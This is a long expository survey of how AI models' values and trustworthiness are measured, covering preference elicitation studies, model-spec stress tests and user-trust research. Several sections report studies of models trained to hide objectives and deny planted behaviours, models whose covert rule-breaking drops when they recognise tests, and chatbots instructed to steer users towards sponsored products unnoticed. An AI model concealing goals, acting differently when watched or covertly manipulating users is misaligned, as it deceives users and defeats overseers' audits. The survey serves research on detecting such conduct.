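In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much such results depend on how researchers ask the questions. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, sometimes listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in the cultural values they expressed. The models' preferences depended on whether they had to give reasons first and, for some values, on whether they rated the letters together or separately.

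Khan and colleagues then repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o and 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it gave that answer in every comparison, so all 11 countries ranked equally.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues reproduced an unequal ranking when they forced a choice. Mazeika and colleagues had already tried the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software tasks, and GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed. But all of those versions forced a choice, so they don't show what happens when the model can decline to make one. The researchers disagree about what the ranking means. Mazeika and colleagues call it a deeply ingrained bias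 that the model may deny if asked directly, while Khan and colleagues think the format of the question largely created it.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that an indifferent model tends to pick the same letter whichever outcome the letter stands for. Averaging over both orders then gives 50%, so any remaining lean must come from the outcomes themselves. This seems right, but the lean could still be trivial, as when someone who thinks two kettles equally good always takes the blue one. The neutral answers don't settle the matter either, because training may have taught GPT-4o to answer "No preference" when asked about the worth of human lives, whatever it would do in other circumstances.

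GPT-4o therefore seems to have had a very strong tendency to decline to rank countries, but it tended to rank them when it had no way to decline. Both are real dispositions, and which one matters depends on the model's job. A shopping assistant always has to name one kettle first, so a forced choice is closer to its situation than a scale with a neutral midpoint. A slight preference that would not show up on such a scale could decide every recommendation between two equally good kettles.

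A more demanding test is whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven. A ladder about kettles, for example, might run from one that lasts a year to one that lasts seven. The researchers had models choose between every step of 100 ladders and 30 unrelated statements. If a model really values what a ladder varies, it should choose each step at least as often as the step below it.

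The models often failed this test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, only 41.3% of its ladders kept the right order throughout, compared with 58.6% when it reasoned. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model, with 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it, so coherence did not consistently increase with size. The smallest version, Nano, scored 25.3% without reasoning and 58.2% with it.

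These scores make the models look more erratic than they are, because one small reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A ladder with seven rungs has six upward steps, and any of them can go wrong. If reversals were independent, Mini's 74.3% would mean that about 5% of the upward steps were reversed, and Nano's 25.3% would mean about 20%. On this measure, Mini with reasoning looks fairly orderly, but Nano without reasoning does not. Ajayi and colleagues are still right that a consistent ranking of a fixed list is weak evidence of values, since a model could rank 500 statements consistently and still misjudge an improvement to one of them.

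*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps explain how both sides can find support. Skalse and colleagues warned that real choices seldom fit the exp(β × value) formula exactly. A model's choices do fit it when the model must answer with a single word piece, because the program uses that formula to pick the next piece. But the "value" recovered this way belongs to the letter "A" in that particular prompt, so it includes anything that makes "A" more likely, even if it has nothing to do with the option "A" stands for. The 2026 paper reports that models were coherent about the economic content of their choices, and that their main failures came from features of the question that should have made no difference.

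### Whether the choices predict anything else

Even a stable ranking may have no influence on the rest of a model's behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models. The fitted rankings were very consistent, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a given country, if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in some cases and near the bottom in others.

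Three other language models judged the entries without knowing about the promised outcome. To check that the judges could detect a difference in quality, the researchers also varied the prompt in other ways:

| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
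| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning pays for something harmful | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, although plain encouragement had a large one. This counts against the idea that a model has goals that it pursues whenever it can. For the last row, the researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and these did affect the writing. Perhaps dispositions that developers train deliberately spread more widely than ones that models pick up by accident, but a single experiment can't establish that.

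Preferences could also show in things other than writing quality. A biased shopping assistant, for example, could recommend paying sellers' products without writing better prose for those sellers. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several other studies in which models' stated values differ from those their choices reveal. A tester who cares about advice should therefore measure it directly and use questionnaires as a source of hypotheses.

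### Values in real conversations

Developers can also study what their models do when real people use them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgement and not just facts. To protect privacy, a Claude model rather than a person read the conversations and labelled the values that each reply stated or implied.

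The analysis produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), but many others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude usually went along with the values its users expressed. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a user asked for help with something harmful or against the rules. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic.

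This method avoids the artificial questions of the other experiments, and it can find things that nobody thought to test for. A few labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were worrying. Most occurred in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210. They were concentrated in particular tasks and led Anthropic's staff to possible *jailbreaks*, attempts by users to talk a model out of following its rules.

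The labels describe how replies look, though, and a corrupt reply would look much the same as an honest one. If the shopping assistant recommended the £46 kettle with a clear and detailed comparison, a reader would label that reply helpful, thorough and professional whether or not the commission had influenced it. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, which shows only that the labels suited the replies. Huang and colleagues accept that values can't be fully inferred from conversations, and that Claude may be too ready to label Claude's replies as helpful. They also discarded features found in only a handful of conversations, so their method would miss a very rare bias.

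Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the labels fit that description. This is some evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's particular values, because nearly every company wants its chatbot to seem helpful and professional.

### Comparing models with their specifications

A model specification allows a better comparison because it records what the developer says it intended. The simplest approach is to give a model difficult requests and check its answers against the document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list to generate more than 300,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats,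 that cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Doing as the user asks conflicts with protecting the company from a bad decision.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two of the models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests. The researchers then asked three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025. All five models complied on 76.1% of a random sample of requests, and all five failed on 1.1%. All five failed on 0.7% of requests where OpenAI's models mostly agreed, and on 9.7% of requests where they disagreed most.

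Zhang and colleagues blame these failures mostly on the specification rather than the models. If five models give very different answers and every answer breaks a rule, there may be no answer that follows all the rules. For example, the Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted information that could be dangerous. When a request might come from an honest researcher or from somebody planning harm, a model can break a rule however it answers.

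The judges also disagreed about the rules. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same verdict on 76.8% of answers. Given how often each found fault, they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. When a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution and the answer provided one, o3 found no false statements and passed it, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission of an established theory as an inaccuracy.

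An observer who finds that a model has broken its specification therefore has several explanations to consider before she concludes anything about the developer. The training may have failed, two rules may conflict, or the judge may have misread a rule. The company may also have published a rule that it never seriously tried to enforce, which would reveal something about its values. She could test this last explanation by checking whether later versions still have the fault after someone has reported it. The figures from 2025 are of limited use for judging current models, because Anthropic has since published a far longer constitution and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec.

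The differences between companies are better evidence of what developers did. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others did, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. All the models received the same requests, so this comparison is like Campanella's comparison of bridges on different parkways. The differences suggest that the companies trained their models differently, but they can't show whether the companies intended these particular differences or just used different text and raters.

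### Finding behaviours that somebody planted

None of these experiments can show how often its method gives the right answer, because nobody knows what values the models really have. One solution is to train a model to have a known fault, hide the fault from investigators, and see whether they can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, even where that system had faults. The researchers invented some of these faults, such as higher scores for recipes that contained chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it messages,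 did not.

This is encouraging for investigators with full access, but four teams are a small sample. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. Training data is particularly revealing when someone has planted a behaviour, because some of the documents will be about it. An investigator who searched the shopping assistant's training data for "commission" might find nothing, because the bias could have come from raters who liked enthusiastic answers.

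Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving researchers from Anthropic only praise while behaving normally with everyone else. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using either a stronger or a weaker method.

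An AI agent replaced human teams as the investigator, so the researchers could run the test 16 times for each model and set of tools. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. With its best tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. The results depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on average 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, where no tool made much difference.

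Ordinary testing can miss the model's praise for Anthropic's researchers, because an investigator who never claims to work at Anthropic will see nothing unusual. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model. One tool had the model write both sides of conversations. The users it invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

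Real investigations would probably be harder than this benchmark. The agent could name ten possible behaviours after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. It would also have named ten for a model with no planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. A list of ten suspicions about the shopping assistant, of which at most one was true, would be of little use to the shopper. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from a model's whole training.

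Planted behaviours are unusual because the experimenters are the designers, so they know what was intended. An investigator who finds such a behaviour has still found only a disposition. If the agent reports that a model favours Russia, its report would be the same whether the developer had planned this or had carelessly used slanted news articles. An investigator couldn't tell which from the model's answers, but might be able to from the training data or the developer's internal messages.

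### Models that recognise tests

Some language models recognise tests, which limits what the tests can show. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, described an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The training made these actions much rarer in tests, but the models also mentioned the possibility of being tested more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering. When the researchers varied how much a model reasoned about being tested, they found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely.

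Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. This doesn't mean the models were trying to deceive anyone. A model may have learned from its training text that people behave well in tests, or only that certain kinds of question go with careful answers. Unlike Volkswagen's engine software, a language model can acquire this ability without anybody intending it, so we can infer very little about the developers from the ability alone.

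The researchers could detect this awareness only because the models wrote it down. Written reasoning is useful evidence in other investigations too. In an experiment in *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI investigator looked for biases planted in models that made clinical judgements. When the investigator could use only prompts, it did better on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79).

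But a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable. Finding no bad motive in the reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that a model is honest. Suppose a tester thinks the shopping assistant is equally likely to be honest or to be serving commissions. If a commission-serving version would have a 90% chance of admitting its motive in the reasoning she reads, finding no admission raises her probability that the assistant is honest to 91%. If that chance were 30%, finding no admission would raise it to only 59%. She also has to guess whether the chance is closer to 90% or 30%.

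### Evidence from inside the model

Someone with white-box access can look for signs of a model's aims in its activations instead of relying on what it writes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a *probe*, to predict the utility of each outcome in their forced choices from the model's activations as it read about that outcome. The probes worked better on larger models and came close to matching the utilities fitted from choices. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but doesn't by itself show that the model uses it.

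To find out whether something inside a model affects its behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens, which is called *steering*. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write a certain kind of computer code more often when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during tests to suppress that recognition. The model then behaved as it did in ordinary use, even though the signs of a test were still there. A tester without access to the model's internals can't do this. It is less clear how well the method would work on a model whose awareness of tests arose by accident, since nobody could check the result without knowing how the model behaves when it is unaware.

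AuditBench found that internal tools, which examined or changed activations, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. A tool that steered models towards honesty reduced the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. In the clinical experiment, three internal methods all helped the investigator find racial biases, but steering made it less likely to find biases about age.

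Internal evidence made a large difference in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which showed only when users asked about specific laws. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics. Topics such as regulation and criticism of government kept appearing, so the agent knew what to ask about next. It still confirmed the behaviour by talking to the model. With each of two tools that needed no internal access, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

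The shopping assistant's activations would therefore be most useful for deciding what to test. If they suggested that the assistant was tracking commission while comparing kettles, the company would have a good reason to run the experiment in which two copies have different paying sellers.

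## How users judge an AI system they cannot inspect

A shopper choosing a kettle can't run two copies of an AI assistant with different paying sellers to compare their advice, and she can't inspect its activations. She can judge it only from one conversation and perhaps a friend's opinion. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people in her position decide whether to trust a system. Whether they decide correctly is a separate question that is harder to study.

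### From cues to a judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trustworthiness Assessment Model, adapted from psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another's personalities. Nobody can see extraversion directly, so an observer infers it from signs such as colourful clothes and talkativeness, and may be wrong. The model treats judgments of AI systems in the same way. A system's *actual trustworthiness* is how far it deserves a person's trust, and its *perceived trustworthiness* is how far she believes it does. She bases that belief on *cues*, which are any observable information she uses to judge the system.

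Actual trustworthiness depends partly on the user. Schlicker and colleagues compare it to a list of requirements. The shopper's list might say that the assistant should know about kettles, keep to her budget and not favour sellers who pay. The assistant's actual trustworthiness is how somebody who knew everything about it would fill in her list. Its perceived trustworthiness is how she fills in the list herself, with blanks where she can't tell. The correct answers can also differ between two people with the same list. In one of the paper's examples, a tool identifies skin cancer correctly 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require 90%, only the light-skinned patient should trust it.

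If trustworthiness depends on users' expectations, people can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. A shopping assistant could meet every criterion for a shopper who has resigned herself to biased advice, although it would be as biased as before. To judge whose interests the assistant serves, it is safer to ask whether she is right about what it does, and to treat what she will tolerate as a separate question.

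According to the model, the accuracy of her judgement about the shopping assistant depends on four conditions. The cues have to be relevant and available, and she has to detect them and use them correctly.

Suppose a user trusts an assistant because it is friendly and sounds like a person. This cue is not *relevant*, because a company can give any assistant a friendly manner, whether or not the company takes commission. Schlicker and colleagues note that a humanlike manner often affects people's judgements even though it may be unrelated to what a system can do.

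The commission contracts would be highly relevant, but they aren't *available* to her. Other missing cues are harder to think of. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that an assistant can favour a product through the questions it asks. If the £46 kettle boils faster, the assistant might ask how much she cares about speed and never ask about noise. She answers truthfully, and the assistant then honestly recommends the kettle that best fits her answers. In the paper's simulation, which had no human participants, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions did. A shopper could check every sentence of such a recommendation and find nothing wrong, because the cue she needs is a question the assistant didn't ask.

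If the company discloses its commission behind a faint link at the bottom of the screen, the cue is relevant and available, but a shopper in a hurry may not *detect* it. If she does read it, she may not *use* it correctly. She might conclude that a company this open about commission would never let it affect the advice, or she might give the disclosure too little weight because the assistant recommended a good toaster last month. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences influence lay people more than the results of large-scale testing do.

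A cue has to meet all four conditions, so moderate problems compound. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A law that forces companies to publish more information improves availability but may not improve the other three.

### Judgements that people pass on

Some of the shopper's cues come from other people's verdicts on the assistant. Schlicker and colleagues call these *secondary cues*, and each verdict can influence the next person's. For example, the company's engineers test the assistant and publish an accuracy figure. A certification body reads the figure, runs some tests and awards a label. A manager sees the label and adopts the assistant. Her staff seem happy with it, and one of them recommends it to the shopper.

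Relying on other people's judgments of an AI assistant saves everybody work, but each person judges it by their own requirements and passes on only the verdict. A shopper's friend may call the assistant great because it is excellent for finishing shopping quickly, which was all the friend wanted. The shopper then assumes that the friend checked for the things the shopper cares about. Information also gets lost as it is passed along. If the assistant's engineers report how often it describes products accurately but not how often it recommends the best one, a certification body may never learn that the second figure exists.

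A secondary cue can change how people respond to a system that has not changed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans stated an economic view that most academic economists reject, then discussed the topic with ChatGPT. Before the discussion, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was biased against their side. Republicans and Democrats had read opposite warnings about the same model, so at least one group had received a misleading cue. Distrust can also be an error, since the warning made participants more likely to keep a belief that the economists considered mistaken.

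### Mental shortcuts

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, look more closely at where cues come from and how people use them. Some cues are in the content a system produces, such as the recommendation and its wording. Others come from transparency features, such as an explanation or a published accuracy figure. Cues also come from the interaction itself, including whether users can adjust settings or correct a mistake.

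People can examine these cues carefully or use a *heuristic*, a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer. Earlier research on websites found dozens of such shortcuts, which could plausibly apply to the shopping assistant too. If the shopper sees that 12,000 people bought the £46 kettle, she may assume that so many buyers can't be wrong. A budget slider may make her feel in control, although she doesn't control how the assistant ranks the kettles within her budget. A row of links to reviews may make the advice look thorough even if she opens none of them. In a survey of 2,500 people about what they noticed when judging a website's credibility, respondents mentioned the look of the design most often.

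It is often sensible for users to rely on shortcuts when judging an AI system. A shopper doesn't have time to investigate every kettle recommendation, and would be well served by the common shortcut of being wary of anything that seems to be trying to sell something. But people tend to rely on shortcuts when they lack the motivation or ability to look closely, so the users who know least about AI are also the most exposed to misleading cues.

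Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry adopt "expensive" cues, which require a company to give something up. As in inverse planning, a choice that required a sacrifice is stronger evidence about a designer than one that didn't. A dishonest company can put "we put you first" on its website almost as easily as an honest one, so the slogan should hardly change the shopper's mind. Suppose, though, that an honest company would open its commission records to outside inspectors with probability 0.3, and a dishonest one with probability 0.03. If the shopper is initially 50% confident that a company is honest, learning that it has opened its records should raise her confidence to 91%. But she has to know which kind of cue she is seeing, and a badge on a screen looks the same whether or not an inspection took place.

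### What people say they go by

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries short descriptions of 16 invented systems, including a stock-picking service and an app that does the grocery shopping. People saw the systems in pairs, chose the one they would be more likely to trust, and could explain why. Inie sorted about 3,000 written answers into four lines of reasoning, and one person could use several. Some people thought a system can't do as well as a human. Some thought nobody should trust what they can't question, so experts should check the output. Some were cautious about anything involving AI, and some thought many real problems are too messy for a computer.

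Many answers were based on mistakes. Several respondents preferred a driverless overnight bus to a driverless lorry because they assumed the bus would have a driver. One thought a system was more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but it did use them, and the description called them "weighted networks". People also drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. Some thought language was an easy subject for a computer because people agree on what words mean, while others thought it was hard because of accents and dialects.

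Hardly any respondents used the terms in which experts discuss the values of AI. Words beginning with "fair" appeared three times in all the answers, as did words beginning with "ethic". Respondents still showed concern about whose interests a system served. Many worried about privacy, and one had heard that automated financial advisers are sometimes designed to work against their customers. Because the systems were imaginary, the survey can show only what people say they would base their judgments on, and their answers can't be checked against what a system actually did.

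People may also judge a system by whether it seems to share their outlook. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between two fact-checking chatbots, one designed to lean left and the other right. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of the conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A shared outlook is a poor reason to choose a fact-checker, though it is a reasonable one for choosing a companion. A shopping assistant could exploit the same preference by sounding thrifty to thrifty users.

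### Trusting more and judging better

Developers often add explanations to AI systems hoping that users will trust them more. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, report that experiments testing this have had mixed and inconclusive results. One possible reason is that a good explanation can lower trust by revealing a fault. If the assistant explained that it chose the £46 kettle because the kettle's description was the longest, the shopper ought to trust the assistant less.

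Visser and colleagues argue that appropriate *reliance* matters, so more trust is not the right goal. Relying on a system means acting on the expectation that it will perform. A user can go wrong by following bad advice, which they call overtrust, or by ignoring good advice, which they call disuse. An invented example shows how a study could miss the difference. Suppose the assistant gives good advice to 70 shoppers out of 100 and bad advice to the other 30. Without explanations, 60 of the 70 follow the good advice and 15 of the 30 follow the bad. With explanations, these figures rise to 67 and 25. The number who follow the assistant rises from 75 to 92, which looks like a success, but the number who decide correctly, by following good advice or rejecting bad, falls from 75 to 72.

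Liao and Sundar cite several experiments in which technically sound explanations led people to rely on AI too much. Judging values adds a further difficulty, because an explanation can be true and still leave out what matters. If an AI system recommends a £46 kettle because it "is quiet and has good reviews", the explanation may be accurate and the shopper may find it convincing, but it doesn't mention a £4 commission on the sale.

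Visser and colleagues suggest that trust and distrust might be two separate attitudes rather than opposite ends of one scale. A shopper could then trust the assistant's knowledge of kettles and still be wary that commission influences its recommendations. They acknowledge that little evidence supports this theory. Holding both attitudes is sensible anyway, because simply trusting the assistant less would lead her to reject good advice along with the bad.

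Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that the field tends to confuse measuring people's trust with measuring whether a system deserves it. In 34 of the papers, they found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the findings about trustworthiness. This suggests that studies do not routinely check whether users are right, although the review did not count such checks directly. These checks are also difficult, because the researcher has to know the correct answer. The surest way to know a chatbot's leaning or motive is to plant it, as researchers did with behaviours in language models.

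### Whether people can tell which way a chatbot leans

People seem to be moderately good at recognising a chatbot's political leaning. Most participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* correctly perceived whether their chatbot leaned left or right, but they were less clear about how far it was from their own position. In a pair of participants, one with a chatbot on the other political side and one with a chatbot on the same side, the first was only 29 percentage points more likely than the second to report the greater political distance.

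In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers told 1,983 people which American party their chatbot represented. When asked afterwards whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, 73.4% gave the answer the researchers intended. The figure ranged from 53.6% to 96.5%, depending on the chatbot's party and whether it was supposed to agree. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been the chatbot's, since a model instructed to disagree can still end up agreeing.

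Commercial models have no official political leaning to compare with users' impressions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that political questionnaires consistently place language models left of centre, and that American users in an earlier study perceived the same slant. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but Khan and colleagues showed that a model's questionnaire answers depend a good deal on the format, so they are an unreliable standard for deciding whether users are right.

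A chatbot's political leaning should be one of its easier values to detect, because it shows in what the chatbot says and most people already have political opinions to compare it with. A shopper who has never thought about kettles has no opinions to compare with the assistant's advice.

### Whether people notice that a chatbot is selling

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called advertising in chatbot answers unacceptable. One respondent worried that people who trust AI often fail to notice hidden advertisements.

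Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers. They tested it on 179 people, some of whom got a version without advertisements. In each group that received advertisements, at least two-thirds noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that two education companies were mentioned because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. In the terms of Schlicker and colleagues' model, these people detected the cue but used it wrongly. About half of those whose chatbot displayed a "Sponsored" label never noticed it.

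Participants rated answers from GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models in the study, as more credible and more helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But if the study had measured only trust, the hidden advertising would have looked like an improvement.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment, the closest to the kettle case. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five advanced models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in five different ways. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering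 and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that put them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
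| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20% in the middle column. The chatbots instructed to persuade did far better, and the five models did not differ significantly.

The low scores came mostly from people who noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of those who faced the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but among those who did, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The chatbot typically used more words to describe sponsored books (67 more on average) and added caveats to the others. Of its techniques, these caveats best predicted that a participant would choose a sponsored book, although the experiment can't show that they caused the choice. To notice this pattern, participants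 would have had to compare the chatbot's tone across several books, but most were presumably thinking about what to read.

The results for the labels are harder to interpret. Participants had a warning and a visible mark on each sponsored book, yet the average score was only 35.1%, and the small drop in sponsored choices was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some participants may also have answered no because they didn't consider promotion that a shop openly declares to be "bias". In that case the score understates how many people saw the labels, but seeing them doesn't seem to have helped much, since 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book.

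Participants' satisfaction did not show whether they had been steered, either. When the researchers offered them a dollar in place of their book, similar shares of all five groups kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots. The steering may have done little harm because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random from popular titles, so a steered reader probably got a decent book. A company that promotes whatever pays the most commission might do its customers more harm. The experiment also covered only one session and one kind of product, and people may become more suspicious as they get used to chatbots that sell.

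The results allow a rough estimate of how much a shopper can learn from her own suspicions. Working back from the scores, about 10% of people reported bias with the neutral chatbot, compared with 22.3% with the openly persuasive one. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be using either one. Sensing that it is steering her should raise her probability that it is the persuasive one from 50% to about 70%, while sensing nothing should lower it only to 46%. For the chatbot told to hide its persuasion, the figures are about 60% and 49%. A shopper who has no suspicions after the £46 recommendation therefore has almost no more reason to think the assistant neutral than she had before she asked.

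## Whether trust requires knowing a system's values

A shopper who can't tell whether her AI assistant is steering her might decide that it doesn't matter, because the assistant has found her a good toaster and a good kettle, and she uses both without asking about their values. Some philosophers think a good record is all anyone needs to trust a machine. Others think she can't properly trust an adviser without knowing something about its reasons, and still others think nobody can trust a machine at all.

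### Reliance and trust

People rely on seat belts and bus timetables because they expect them to work, even though neither can care about the people who use them. Most philosophers think trust involves reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an influential paper, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us as well as their abilities. She can't always take her rubber tree on her travels, for example, so she has to leave it with someone else. If she trusts that person, she relies on them to wish her well and to be able to water a plant. In a later lecture, *Trust*, she adds that trust has a feel, which people notice most when they lose it, as when they walk from a friendly neighbourhood into a tense one.

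The difference shows when something goes wrong. Baier can be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler breaks and the rubber tree dies, but she can also feel betrayed if the neighbour who promised to water the tree sells it. Durán and Pozzi (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, that it would be odd to expect loyalty from a lamp or demand an apology from a car.

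Goodwill is one of several candidates for what trust adds. When we trust a friend to keep a secret, an *affective* account says we do so because we think she cares about us. On a *normative* account, we trust her because we think she ought to keep it and will do as she ought. On a *rational choice* account, we bet that she will keep it, whatever her motives. Only the rational choice account easily fits a shopping assistant, because software doesn't care about shoppers or have duties to them.

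### The broker who makes money the wrong way

The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that trust requires more than a good record. He imagines giving his savings to a broker who earns him a good return and steals nothing. But she invests the money in fossil fuels, knowing that he is strongly committed to fighting climate change. He could justifiably feel betrayed, even though she did the job well. Acting on someone's behalf therefore includes respecting their values while doing what they asked.

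His argument about AI can be set out in three steps:

1. Trusting someone with a task is fitting only if we have good reason to believe that they are competent and will act on our behalf.
2. To have good reason to believe this, we need some insight into how and why they would do the task.
3. Deep learning hides how and why a system reaches its results.

It follows that trusting a deep learning system is inappropriate, however accurate it is. Von Eschenbach's example is Deep Patient, which learned from the medical records of 700,000 patients to predict illnesses such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer. It predicted illness better than simpler methods did, but its developers couldn't explain its predictions. On his view, doctors might rely on such a system but shouldn't trust it.

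Von Eschenbach wants reasons for a system's particular decisions, not a full account of its workings. Similarly, a patient can trust her doctor without understanding the biology of her disease, provided she has reason to think the doctor is competent and wants her to get better. A complete list of a model's weights would not help the shopper, just as a scan of the broker's brain would not help her client.

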